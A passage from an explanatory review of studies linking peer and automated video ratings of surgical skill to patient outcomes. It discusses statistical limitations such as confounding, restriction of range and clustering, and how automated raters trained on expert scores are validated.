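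As a check, the researchers sorted complications into two groups before analysing the results. The first contained problems that a surgeon's technique could plausibly cause, such as bleeding, leaks and wounds that reopen, and the second contained problems with little obvious connection to technique, such as heart attacks and urinary infections. If the ratings measure technique, higher ratings should go with fewer complications in the first group but not in the second. If they mostly reflect working in a good hospital or treating healthier patients, higher ratings should go with fewer complications in both.

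| | Skill-related problems | Skill-unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated surgeons | 29.5% | 24.3% |
| Highest-rated surgeons | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| P value for the difference | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with rating | −0.51 | −0.20 |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but neither difference between the groups of surgeons was statistically significant. The correlation was significant for skill-related problems but not for unrelated ones.

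That contrast gives some support to the idea that technique matters, but the check depends on whether the two relationships differ from each other, and it was too small to settle that. Each extra point on the rating went with 3.9 percentage points fewer skill-related problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.5) and 1.4 percentage points fewer unrelated problems (interval from 5.4 fewer to 2.6 more). Those intervals overlap so much that the true effects could easily be the same.

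### A simpler operation

In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019) tried the same approach in Michigan on a less demanding operation than a bypass. Peers rated 25 surgeons between 2.73 and 4.60. The ratings had no clear link with overall complication rates. The correlation was 0.213, so if anything higher-rated surgeons had slightly more complications, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.56.

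The highest-rated quarter did have fewer bleeds (0.85% against 1.27%) and fewer reoperations (0.24% against 0.92%). Manual skill alone probably doesn't explain those differences, because these surgeons also operated differently. In the top quarter, 83% reinforced the line of staples along the stomach and 83% inspected their work with an endoscope, while nobody in the bottom quarter did either. Reinforcing the staples might reduce bleeding regardless of the surgeon's skill.

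In *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy*, Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020) had at least ten peers judge nine specific manoeuvres in each of 30 surgeons' videos, including where the surgeon placed the stapler and how wide the remaining stomach was. These choices are easier to write down than "respect for tissue". Surgical complications occurred in 1.54% of patients whose surgeons were rated in the top quarter and 2.75% of those whose surgeons were rated in the bottom quarter.

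The two studies measured different outcomes, so they don't show whether specific criteria work better than general ratings. The later study counted only surgical complications, while the earlier one found no link between general ratings and complications overall. In the earlier study, surgeons with higher general ratings did have patients with fewer bleeds and reoperations. A fair comparison would test both forms of rating against the same outcomes.

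### Weight loss and survival

The ratings did not predict weight loss, which is the reason people have a gastric bypass. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* followed 3,631 patients for a year. Their 20 surgeons, apparently the same group as in 2013, had ratings from 2.6 to 4.8. Patients of the highest-rated quarter of surgeons lost 67.2% of their excess weight, compared with 68.5% for patients of the lowest-rated quarter. High blood pressure and sleep apnoea resolved about equally often in both groups. Diabetes resolved more often in patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8% against 72.8%).

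Balvardi offers a likely explanation. Most of the forms in this research score dexterity and tissue handling, which matter for early problems such as bleeding and infection. They capture less of the thinking that may decide whether an operation works in the long run. Surgeons also differ in how they build a bypass, such as in how much bowel they reroute, and none of the studies she reviewed accounted for these differences. A developer who used these ratings as a reward would reward safer bypasses, but not more effective ones.

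In colon cancer surgery, by contrast, patients of the highest-rated surgeons were more likely to survive long term. Stenger (2020), in *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer*, describes a study of 15 surgeons from the Illinois network and 609 of their patients. Five years after surgery, 79% of the patients of the highest-rated third of surgeons were alive, compared with 55% for the middle third and 60% for the lowest. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate in the top group was about a third of that in the bottom group (hazard ratio 0.31, confidence interval 0.18 to 0.54). The link remained after excluding deaths in the first 90 days, so fatal complications soon after surgery do not explain it.

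That is a surprisingly large effect for technique alone. A better surgeon might improve survival by removing the cancer more completely, but the number of lymph nodes examined, one sign of complete removal, did not differ significantly after adjustment. The five highest-rated surgeons also did more than twice as many operations as the others, according to The Cancer Letter's *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (2020). The researchers accept that the ratings may partly reflect how much surgeons operate or how closely they follow guidelines.

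Volume causes the same difficulty in most of this research. In the 2019 sleeve study, the top quarter of surgeons did 224 sleeve operations a year and the bottom quarter did 73. Practice may well make surgeons more skilful, in which case volume improves outcomes through skill. But a surgeon who operates often may also have a more experienced team and a ward that spots problems early, which help the patient but don't appear in the video.

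### Whether a rating carries over to other operations

Developers would like a score on one kind of task to predict performance on other kinds. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested this by using ratings of 20 surgeons' bypass videos to predict their results in sleeve gastrectomy. The ratings did not predict complication rates, which were 5.7% for the top quarter, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. The top-rated surgeons were faster, however, taking 76 minutes against 88 for the bottom quarter, so the ratings did capture something that also applied to sleeve gastrectomy.

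The Illinois study found the opposite. Surgeons rated higher on a single colon operation had lower complication rates across all their procedures, with 6.9% in the highest-rated group and 9.4% in the lowest.

That is probably weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because more than a third of "all procedures" were the colon operations themselves, and the paper does not show the results for the others alone. The correlations are also almost identical between the two, at −0.54 for complications and −0.60 for reoperations. Data from different operations would rarely agree so exactly, so the statistical model probably used much of the same information in both analyses.

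The two results may also be compatible. Complications are much more common after colon surgery than after sleeve gastrectomy, so skill can make a larger difference to how many patients have them.

### Scoring the same operation that the patient had

The studies so far judged a surgeon on one video and then looked at other patients' outcomes. A more direct method is to score each patient's own operation. *Video Grading of Bile Duct Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy Predicts Bile Leak* (Zwart, van den Broek and colleagues, 2025) did this for 259 patients in the Netherlands. In a pancreatoduodenectomy, the surgeon removes the head of the pancreas and then sews the bile duct to the bowel. A grader scored the sewing on a version of OSATS that runs from 6 to 30.

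Bile leaked in 5.1% of patients whose operation scored above 21, and in 12.5% of the rest. Neither the difficulty of the join nor speed seems to explain the difference, since both groups had the same median bile duct width and the same median time to complete the join, 38 minutes.

Three features of the study make the result less secure:

- There were only 18 leaks, ten in the high-scoring group and eight in the low-scoring one. From those counts, the odds ratio is 0.38 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 1.0, which only just reaches "no effect".
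- The researchers chose 21 as the dividing line because it gave the biggest difference. Other dividing lines also separated the groups, but less strongly. A line chosen in this way will usually do worse on new patients.
- A second, less experienced grader scored 65 of the videos, and the two graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.255.

The low agreement between graders suggests that the link between scores and leaks may depend on one trained person's judgement rather than on the form. Another hospital that adopted the same form and pass mark might not get the same protection against leaks.

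### When everyone scores about the same

The clearest null result comes from *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026), which studied 164 complex robotic operations on the oesophagus, stomach, liver and pancreas at four hospitals. At least two expert surgeons scored each video with GEARS. Complications were common, affecting just over half the patients, but the GEARS score did not predict them. The odds ratio for each extra point was 1.218 (confidence interval 0.807 to 1.836).

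The scores hardly varied. On a scale from 5 to 25, the mean was 19.9 and the standard deviation 0.86, so about two-thirds of the operations probably scored between 19 and 21. A score cannot predict much if nearly everyone gets the same one. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and its effect is easy to calculate if the underlying relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it:

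*r* = *ρu* / √(1 − *ρ*² + *ρ*²*u*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation in a varied group, *u* is the narrower group's spread of scores divided by the varied group's, and *r* is the correlation to expect in the narrower group.

In the Illinois study, the standard deviation was 0.6 on a scale four points wide, or 15% of the scale. In the robotic study, it was 0.86 on a scale 20 points wide, or about 4%. That makes *u* about 0.29. A correlation of −0.54 would shrink to −0.18, and detecting it reliably would take about 240 operations. The comparison is rough, because one study correlated surgeons' average results and the other looked at individual patients. But it shows how a real link could go undetected in a study of 164 operations.

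The spread may be narrow because the surgeons were all about equally good, in which case the form is not at fault. Or the surgeons may have differed in ways that short clips and five broad qualities do not capture. Favazza and colleagues had no figures for agreement between raters, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

### Operating time

The length of the operation did predict complications in the robotic study. Each extra minute raised the odds by 0.7%, which compounds to about 52% for an extra hour. Complications followed 33% of operations shorter than the median and 70% of longer ones.

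Operating time therefore predicted complications better than two experts' ratings did, but that does not make it a better measure of skill. Patients whose operations took longer were more likely to have had chemotherapy before surgery and previous operations, both of which suggest harder cases. A difficult tumour lengthens the operation and makes complications more likely, whoever is operating. A surgeon who hurried would shorten the operation without making the tumour easier to remove. Among the longer operations, additional time did not predict complications.

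The analysis may also have understated the link between ratings and patient outcomes. Favazza and colleagues put the GEARS score and the operating time into the same statistical model, which estimates the effect of each with the other held constant. If good technique helps patients partly by shortening operations, and so their time under anaesthetic, holding time constant would remove that part of the benefit from the GEARS result. Higher scores did go with shorter operations (a correlation of −0.275), so this may have happened to some extent.

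### How hard cases distort the results

Case difficulty can bias the results in either direction. When researchers score the same operation whose outcome they track, difficulty tends to exaggerate the link between rating and outcome. Inflamed tissue that bleeds easily will make a good surgeon look hesitant and also make a complication more likely. The low score and the bad outcome then have the same cause, and better technique might not have prevented either.

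When researchers compare surgeons, differences in case difficulty can hide or even reverse the link between ratings and outcomes, because doctors send the hardest patients to the best surgeons. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, the Michigan kidney study, found that when surgeons' skill scores were one point higher, cancer at the edge of the removed tissue was 8.2 percentage points less common and readmission was 5.7 points less common. But clamping the kidney's blood supply for more than 30 minutes, which surgeons try to avoid, was 9.4 points more common. The researchers suggest that higher-scoring surgeons receive difficult cases that need longer clamping.

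They had already adjusted for the tumour's size and position and for the patient's age and other illnesses. If their explanation is right, the adjustment missed much of what makes a case hard. That could have distorted the favourable results too, although there it would have made the better surgeons look worse than they are.

### What the two reviews add

One of two reviews that have tried to combine this evidence, *The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes* (Balvardi, 2022), covers 11 studies, which Balvardi judged too different to pool. Better ratings went with fewer complications in six of the seven studies that examined complications, fewer reoperations in three of four, and fewer readmissions in one of four. Five of the eight studies of short-term outcomes had a high risk of bias. Of the three with a low risk, two linked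 better ratings to fewer complications.

Woods and colleagues pooled their seven studies. Patients of the highest-rated surgeons had much lower odds of any complication than patients of the lowest-rated (odds ratio 0.37, confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). No study found that higher skill went with worse outcomes overall.

The two reviews share several studies, so neither independently confirms the other. In the pooled review, the 2013 bypass study supplied more than half the patients and dominates the results. Caresyntax, a surgical data company that employs the first author, sponsored that review, and another of its authors, Jonah Stulberg, had led the Illinois study.

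In the pooled results, the highest-rated surgeons' patients had far lower odds of medical complications such as pneumonia, kidney failure and heart attacks (odds ratio 0.23), but a smaller reduction in the odds of bleeding (0.66). This is odd, because technique ought to affect bleeding more directly than it affects the heart and lungs.

Surgical skill could itself prevent medical complications in at least two ways. The lowest-rated bypass surgeons took 39 minutes longer than the highest-rated, and the extra time patients spend under anaesthetic and lying still could plausibly lead to pneumonia and blood clots. A surgical mistake can also cause a medical complication, as when a leak leads to an infection that damages the kidneys.

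The other explanation is that highly rated surgeons tend to work at better hospitals. A hospital whose staff get patients out of bed early and notice fevers quickly will have fewer cases of pneumonia, however its surgeons operate. The Illinois check was designed to detect this, and it found little connection between the ratings and problems unrelated to technique. But the bypass study carries more weight in the pooled figures, and we would expect a stronger link with pneumonia than with bleeding if hospitals were responsible for part of the result.

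### An interval that is too narrow

That medical result comes from just two studies, and its confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.27 is narrow mostly because of the method.

Woods and colleagues used the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which estimates uncertainty from how far apart the studies' results are. This works well with many studies. With two studies of equal weight, the standard error is half the gap between their results on a logarithmic scale, and the method multiplies it by 12.7 to allow for having so few studies. If the two results happen to be nearly the same, the interval is narrow even after this multiplication. The method would give an interval of 0.19 to 0.27 for two odds ratios of about 0.227 and 0.233.

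Two small studies can easily produce similar results by chance, which can make the interval misleadingly narrow. The interval for bleeding, for example, runs from 0.65 to 0.68. Estimating an odds ratio that precisely would ordinarily require something like 15,000 patients with bleeds in each group, but the seven studies together covered only 17,932 procedures. Both figures are better read as two studies agreeing on the direction of the effect than as precise estimates.

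### Why more patients would not help much

The kidney study has a similar problem. Its estimate for cancer at the edge of the tissue, 8.2 points lower for each point of skill, has a confidence interval from 7.2 to 9.2. With only ten surgeons in the analysis, the estimate could be that precise only if skill and outcome had a correlation of about 0.99, which is hardly believable in medicine. The calculation probably treated each patient as separate evidence about skill.

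They are not separate, because patients of the same surgeon share that surgeon's skill, hospital and team. Suppose that the choice of surgeon accounts for 2% of the variation in whether patients have complications. If each surgeon has *m* patients, then *n* patients in total are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.02]

The 2013 bypass study had 10,343 patients and 20 surgeons, or about 517 patients each. On this assumption, those patients provide about as much information as 900 independent patients. With the same 20 surgeons, doubling the number of patients would raise that figure only to about 950, and no number of extra patients could raise it past 1,000. Doubling the number of surgeons, with the same number of patients each, would double the figure.

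More patients give a better estimate of each surgeon's complication rate, but the comparison still includes only 20 surgeons. It takes about 25 surgeons to detect a correlation of −0.54 reliably, and about 85 to detect one of −0.3. The largest study in the pooled review had 85 surgeons, from a British training programme, but only 171 operations, or about two per surgeon, which is too few to estimate any one surgeon's complication rate well.

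Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. With 17 surgeons, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.48 to reach statistical significance. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of that size would either miss it or report it as much stronger than it is. The large effects reported in this literature are therefore probably overestimates, even if the link is real.

The surgeons were also volunteers, so those with the most to fear from a rating may have stayed away. That would narrow the range of skill and weaken the observed link between ratings and outcomes. It is equally possible that some weaker surgeons joined because they wanted feedback.

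### Why not score outcomes instead?

Complications are too rare for us to learn much about one surgeon from them, so there is a reason to rate videos of surgery even if patients' recovery is what matters.

Suppose that one surgeon's true complication rate is 5% and another's is 10%. The second is twice as dangerous, and a patient would certainly want to know. The number of operations that each surgeon must perform before a comparison is likely to reveal the difference is:

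*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ at 0.05 and *p*₂ at 0.10, the answer is about 430 operations each. The same formula gives very different answers for the differences in the studies above:

| True rates to tell apart | Operations per surgeon |
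|---|---|
| 5.2% and 14.5% (complications, gastric bypass) | 160 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 15.5% and 20.6% (complications, colon surgery) | 890 |
| 0.05% and 0.26% (deaths, gastric bypass) | 5,500 |

A busy obesity surgeon who does 240 operations a year would reach 430 in less than two years. The surgeons in the Illinois study averaged 26 colon operations a year and would need 34 years to reach 890. The urologists in the kidney study did a median of nine operations a year, so even 430 would take them 48 years. Comparing one surgeon with a well-established average takes fewer operations than comparing two surgeons, about 185 to tell 10% from 5%, but at nine kidney operations a year that would still take 20 years.

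These figures depend on the patients being equally ill and the surgeon's skill staying the same, neither of which is likely over decades. Scoring surgeons on outcomes also gives them a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

A rating takes one video and about ten colleagues' time, and it can show a surgeon what to change. But it only moderately predicts an individual surgeon's results. Even by the Illinois figure, ratings account for only 26% of the variation between surgeons' complication rates. Outcomes are more useful for checking a rating system than for replacing it. Rated videos and a few years of patient records from a few hundred surgeons would be enough to show whether higher ratings go with better recovery, but nobody has yet assembled these data.

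## Automated raters trained on surgeons' scores

Rating several hundred surgeons would take a lot of other surgeons' time. In *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, one rater spent about 100 hours marking skill and errors in less than four and a half hours of video. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict the scores surgeons would give.

An automated rater trained on surgeons' scores is effectively a reward model. So far researchers have used these raters to assess surgeons, not to train other systems, so the results bear on claim 4, that a cheaper judge can preserve the experts' standard.

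### From video to predicted score

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SurgSkill-Bench*, describe a typical recent system and the dataset they built to test it. The dataset has 214 clips of surgical training simulations, each about a minute long. Two or more experts scored each clip from 1 to 5 on six OSATS dimensions and wrote comments. The system works in four steps:

1. Software picks 16 frames from the clip.
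2. An existing vision model, which the researchers leave unchanged, turns the frames into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the images.
3. A small new network turns the features into six predicted scores.
4. Training adjusts the new network to reduce the squared difference between each prediction and the experts' average score.

Other systems start from recorded instrument movements instead of video frames, but the later steps are similar. Both kinds of system are trained to predict the experts' average score and then tested against it, so a model that reproduces the average gets a perfect test result even where the average is wrong.

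### Motion metrics and a dataset of eight surgeons

The first automated systems measured movement and did not try to predict scores. *Automated assessment of simulated laparoscopic surgical skill performance using deep learning* (Power, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that followed instruments with electromagnetic or optical trackers or with a robot's own position data. In the early 2000s, researchers began to locate instruments in the video itself. Measures such as speed and completion time could separate novices from experts on practice tasks, but the software lost track of an instrument tip whenever something hid it.

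The standard source of scored recordings for training automated raters is JIGSAWS, a 2014 dataset in which eight surgeons performed practice tasks with a surgical robot. It includes 39 recordings of suturing and 36 of knot tying, with video and 76 measurements of the robot's movements taken 30 times a second. One surgeon scored every recording on six items, so a model trained on JIGSAWS learns a single person's judgement of the work of eight surgeons.

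### Recognising the surgeon instead of the skill

Having so few surgeons complicates testing a model. Researchers normally hold back some recordings from training for the test. If they split the data by recording, the same surgeon will appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognizing who is operating.

Suppose eight surgeons each made five recordings, and 80% of the variation in scores lies between surgeons. A model could identify each surgeon from her usual hand position, or from the lighting on the day she was filmed, and predict the average score of her other four recordings. Its predictions would correlate with the true scores at about 0.87, but it would have learned nothing about suturing and would have no basis for scoring a ninth surgeon.

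The remedy is to hold back all of a surgeon's recordings together. Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, tested seven models on the JIGSAWS suturing data both ways. Four of them show how much the effect varies. The figures are average rank correlations with the surgeon's scores:

| Model's input and design | Surgeons also in training data | New surgeons |
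|---|---|---|
| Video, without modelling change over time | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| Video, with modelling of change over time | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Motion data, recurrent network | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Motion data, transformer network | 0.560 | −0.013 |

Of the seven models, the one that ranked first with familiar surgeons ranked sixth with new ones, while the second model in the table did almost as well with new surgeons as with familiar ones. Dividing the data by recording can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model and overestimate its performance.

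The 0.898 also looks too high compared with human agreement. *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing* reports that two other trained raters scored ten JIGSAWS recordings, and that their totals correlated with the published totals at 0.81 and 0.87. Ten recordings give only a rough estimate, but a model that agrees with a surgeon more closely than other raters do may have learned that surgeon's scoring quirks, or learned to recognize who was operating.

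### A large gain from choosing different frames

Dang and colleagues divided their data by video because their records of who performed each task were incomplete. They say their results do not show how well the models would score new participants.

Their most striking result came from changing only how the software chose its 16 frames from each clip. The standard method spaced them evenly. The alternative kept a frame only if it differed enough from the last one kept. This left an average of 80 frames out of more than 3,000, from which the software took 16 in order.

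For a model called VideoMAE, the new frames raised the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) from 0.57 to 0.86. Here, the AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random clip from those that scored above the median than to a random clip from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The median is only a convenient dividing line in this dataset and does not mark competence.

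Some of the evenly spaced frames may have been wasted on moments when little was happening. But 16 frames from a one-minute clip are about four seconds apart on average, so they cannot show how smoothly an instrument moved between them. The models must be using something else, such as the state of the tissue, how much of the task is finished, or details that identify the trainee.

The size of the errors is another reason for caution. With the new frames, VideoMAE's mean squared error was 0.04. If a clip's score is the average of two raters' scores, and their random errors cannot be predicted from the video, the model's error cannot be smaller than the error in that average. For the error in the average to be as low as 0.04, two raters giving whole-number scores would have to match exactly about 84% of the time and never differ by more than a point, which would be unusually close agreement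 on qualities such as respect for tissue. If the raters agreed less than this, the model must have been able to predict some of their errors. This could happen if a rater was harsh on all of one trainee's clips and some of those clips were in the training data.

Figures for agreement between the raters would help settle the matter, and Dang and colleagues plan to analyse that agreement. They report a kappa of 0.85 for VideoMAE, but this measures agreement between the model's rounded predictions and the experts' rounded average. They warn readers not to treat it as a measure of human reliability, since it does not compare the experts with one another.

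Dang and colleagues also tested models that received the experts' written comments along with the video. With evenly spaced frames, the comments raised another model's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.81. The same experts wrote the comments and gave the scores, so a comment such as "rough with the tissue" could reveal a low score. They acknowledge this and report those results separately. With the better frames, comments added little, and the best AUROC was 0.88.

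### Scoring by criteria the model has not seen

Most of these models can score only the items in their training data. In *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction*, Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues (2026) tried to build one that could score a new criterion given as text, much as a human rater can use a new scoring form.

Their model turns each written description on the OSATS scale into a point in a mathematical space, and the points for levels 1, 3 and 5 form a path. It then predicts a point from the video and assigns the score at the nearest place on the path, so a point halfway between the descriptions for 3 and 5 gets a 4. This suits the data because 80% of the raters' average scores fell between the described levels.

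The researchers trained it on AIxSuture, which has 314 videos of 157 medical students stitching by hand. Three raters scored each video on eight items. The researchers kept each student's videos together when splitting the data. On 46 test videos, the best version's total scores correlated with the raters' at 0.91. It sorted 85% of the videos correctly into three skill levels, compared with 73% to 75% for earlier published models. A model that predicted the scores directly, without the descriptions, reached a correlation of 0.88, so the descriptions added little when the items were familiar.

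For the harder test, they trained a version on only two items, instrument handling and knowledge of the procedure. They then asked it to score JIGSAWS recordings on six other items. The table gives rank correlations with the JIGSAWS surgeon's total scores:

| Method | Suturing | Knot tying |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Model that matches videos to descriptions | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Length of recording, shorter ranked higher | 0.34 | 0.72 |

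Time alone ranked the performances better than either model did. The models saw a fixed number of short clips from each recording, so they had no direct information about its length. The new model relied more on relevant parts of the picture, as the areas that most influenced its scores overlapped with the instruments and thread about twice as much as the other model's did, but its rankings were slightly worse.

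The test changed the criteria, the type of surgery and the rater all at once, so the new wording may not have caused the poor result. Holding back some of the AIxSuture items from training, then testing the model on them with the same kind of video, would isolate the effect of the wording. Even a good result could mislead, because raters who form one overall impression give similar scores on every item. A model that had learned only that impression would appear to understand any new criterion. Researchers could check for this by giving the model a criterion that good surgeons often fail and seeing whether it gives them lower scores.

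### Scoring while the surgeon works

Hu and colleagues also had their models score the suturing continuously, in windows of less than two seconds, so that a trainee could correct a fault during the task. JIGSAWS has only one set of scores per recording, so every window was given the scores for the whole recording. If the prediction dips at the fortieth second, there is no expert score for that moment to check it against. Hu and colleagues propose collecting scores for every ten seconds.

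When a surgeon pulled the needle through, the score from the motion model often rose sharply while the score from the video model fell. Hu and colleagues think the motion model gave a high score because the pull was smooth, while the video showed the skin stretching, sometimes enough to risk a tear. Their results for respect for tissue fit that explanation. With new surgeons, the correlation was 0.52 for a motion model, 0.73 for a video model and 0.81 for one that combined the two. If a developer leaves out the data that show the damage, more training on the same motion data will not make up for it.

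### Doing without expert scores

Another approach avoids expert scores. Power and colleagues trained a model to classify the person in a practice video as a novice, a trainee or an expert, using 106 videos from 40 people. It reached an AUROC of 0.92. The labels take no effort to produce, but they record career stage, so the model cannot learn from them that a particular consultant is clumsy.

Avoiding expert scores makes more sense in ureteroscopy, where the experts in Conti and colleagues' study hardly agreed. Li, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *RAUL*, calculated the camera's path from the video alone. An expert first explored each of ten silicone kidneys slowly, which gave the software a map. The software then matched frames from later videos to it. It located 86% of frames, compared with 50% without the map, and its average position error was about half a millimetre.

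Ten residents then explored the same kidneys, producing 98 usable videos. The more experienced residents moved the camera more smoothly and took shorter paths, and their average time, adjusted for kidney size, was 44% shorter. The statistical tests treated the videos as independent, although they came from only ten people, five in each group.

A shorter path was a fair measure in this study because an expert guided every resident to explore the whole kidney. Without that guidance, a resident could shorten the path by missing a branch and any stones in it. Stones left behind are a major reason patients need another operation. Li and colleagues plan to add measures of which branches the camera visits.

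### When the recordings change

Most automated raters have been tested only narrowly. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2025), a systematic review, found 37 studies of AI for skill assessment and training. Only about five used real operations, and three tested their systems on external data or data from several centres.

In *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024) trained models on 99 videos of one step in cataract surgery, labelled "expert" or "novice" based on an expert's ratings. The baseline model had an AUROC of 0.82 on videos from that set, but 0.37, worse than chance, on 51 videos made at the same institution a few years later.

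Residents had performed all the later operations, and the videos were on average more than twice as long. The model may have learned cues, such as pace, that no longer separated good work from bad. But only five of the later videos counted as expert, so the confidence interval for the 0.37 runs from 0.06 to 0.68. The result shows that the model's earlier success did not carry over to the later videos, but it doesn't reliably show that the model ranked surgeons backwards.

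Wan and colleagues also examined which parts of the image influenced the model. In one frame with no instrument in view, the model gave most weight to the bottom left corner. They trained other versions to focus on the instrument tips, and the best of these improved the result on the later videos to 0.67. But they tried more than a dozen versions, and the best of that many is likely to score well partly by luck.

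Automated raters have also struggled with real operations. *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing* tested a model on stitching during prostate removal. Two raters' OSATS scores correlated at 0.78, while the model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the human scores. The test set was about 11 videos, so the true rank correlation could be anywhere from below zero to almost 0.8. The paper also expresses the result as 82% "accuracy", but most of the surgeons were highly skilled and had similar scores, so a model could achieve a small average error by giving everybody nearly the same score.

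*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) argues that a score should be shown to remain valid across procedures and hospitals before it is used for certification. It also calls for evidence that equipment, camera angle, the patient's build and the surgeon's preferred style do not distort the score.

### Errors that fall unevenly on surgeons

A model can be accurate on average and still be biased against some surgeons. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (2023), Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues examined this problem in SAIS, a system that rates stitches as high or low skill. They trained it on operations at the University of Southern California (USC) and also tested it at hospitals in Germany and Houston.

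They measured how often SAIS was right when it rated a stitch as low skill. For pushing the needle through tissue, the results were:

| Hospital | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| USC | 85% | 75% |
| Houston | 57% | 80% |

SAIS wrongly marked down experts more often at USC and novices more often in Houston, so an audit at USC alone would have missed the problem for novices. The Houston data came from only five surgeons, so one or two of them could account for much of the result there.

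Part of the gap may also arise because experts make fewer poor stitches. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of good stitches and 80% of poor ones, whoever is operating. If half of the novices' stitches and 30% of the experts' stitches are poor, the model's low-skill ratings will be right 80% of the time for novices but 63% of the time for experts. Kiyasseh and colleagues still found a gap after retraining SAIS on data balanced by skill and experience, but balancing the training data would not by itself remove this effect from the test.

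To reduce the bias, they had people mark the frames that justified a low rating, and trained SAIS to predict both the rating and those frames. This helped, but unevenly. For surgeons grouped by the size of the patient's prostate, it improved the worst-off group's figure by 19% at USC and 1% in Germany. Two other remedies, extra data and earlier training on surgical video, reduced mistaken low ratings but increased mistaken high ones.

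The training labels limit what SAIS can show about tacit standards. The companion paper, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues' *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023), explains how the team made them. Medical students and residents rated needle handling as low skill if the surgeon grasped the needle three or more times. The raters trained until they agreed on more than 80% of ratings, and the team resolved remaining disagreements by keeping the lowest rating. SAIS therefore learned a rule that experts had already written down, as did the crowd that scored the critical view of safety after a tutorial.

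### The ceiling set by expert scores

A model trained on expert scores can become more consistent than the experts. If one rater's OSATS scores have a reliability of 0.68, the middle of the published range, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.86. A perfect measure of what the raters had in common would correlate with that average at only about 0.93, and a fourth surgeon's scores would correlate with it at about 0.77.

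Cheng and colleagues' best model reached 0.91 against the average of three raters' scores. If those raters were about as reliable as raters in other studies, the model predicted the panel's scores better than another surgeon would have, and almost as well as any predictor could. A model can do better than a surgeon because it can't learn one rater's lapses of attention from the video.

Models do learn the biases that raters share. In the earlier example of the steady camera, a quarter of the variation that surgeons agreed on had nothing to do with skill. A model that perfectly predicted the surgeons' shared judgement would correlate with real skill at only √0.75, or about 0.87. Testing would not reveal the problem, because the test scores contain the same bias.

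Averaging can also hide disagreement. *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* (2025) describes a surgeon who pulls tissue to the ideal tension for cutting and causes slight bleeding. One rater would record a minor error and another might not. A model trained on the average of their scores would learn to predict half an error, a score neither rater would give.

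A model that matches surgeons' scores therefore does not show whether it has learned the tacit standard or something that usually accompanies it. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing one thing at a time, as Kelly and colleagues did with playback speed. For example, they could add camera shake to a clip and see whether its score falls. This method only detects biases that researchers think to test.

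### Whether automated scores predict recovery

Patients' recovery can be used to check a model without relying on surgeons' opinions. If a model predicted recovery better than the surgeons whose scores trained it, it would seem to have detected something they missed.

The comparison has to be with a large panel, though. Suppose the surgeons' shared judgement correlates with recovery at 0.50. A single rater with a reliability of 0.40 would then manage only 0.32, and the average of three such raters 0.41. A model that had learned only the shared judgement would reach 0.50, beating the three raters simply by removing their noise. It would have to exceed 0.50 to show that it had learned something beyond that judgement. The researchers would also need to account for difficult cases, which a model might recognise from the video.

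None of the studies described here ran that test, and few looked at outcomes at all. *Automated analysis of operative video in surgical training* (Dick, Boyle and colleagues, 2024) found 13 studies of automated video analysis of trainees' operations up to September 2023, none of which reported patient outcomes.

The best evidence comes from prostate removal, after which many patients temporarily lose bladder control. The first SAIS paper, *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* (2023), compared the system's ratings with whether patients had regained control after three months. The odds of recovery were 1.31 times as high when SAIS rated the needle driving as high skill (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.58). That analysis counted several clips from each operation separately, although they shared one patient and one outcome. With one combined rating per operation,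 the odds ratio was 1.89, but the confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.76, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

*Capturing relationships between suturing sub-skills to improve automatic suturing assessment* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the decisive test because it compared a model with human raters. Forty-three urologists and trainees at five institutions stitched on a simulator, and raters scored six parts of each stitch as high or low skill. The researchers trained a model on data from four institutions at a time and tested it on the fifth. They then used the human scores and the model's scores separately to predict whether the participating surgeons' real patients would regain bladder control within three months.

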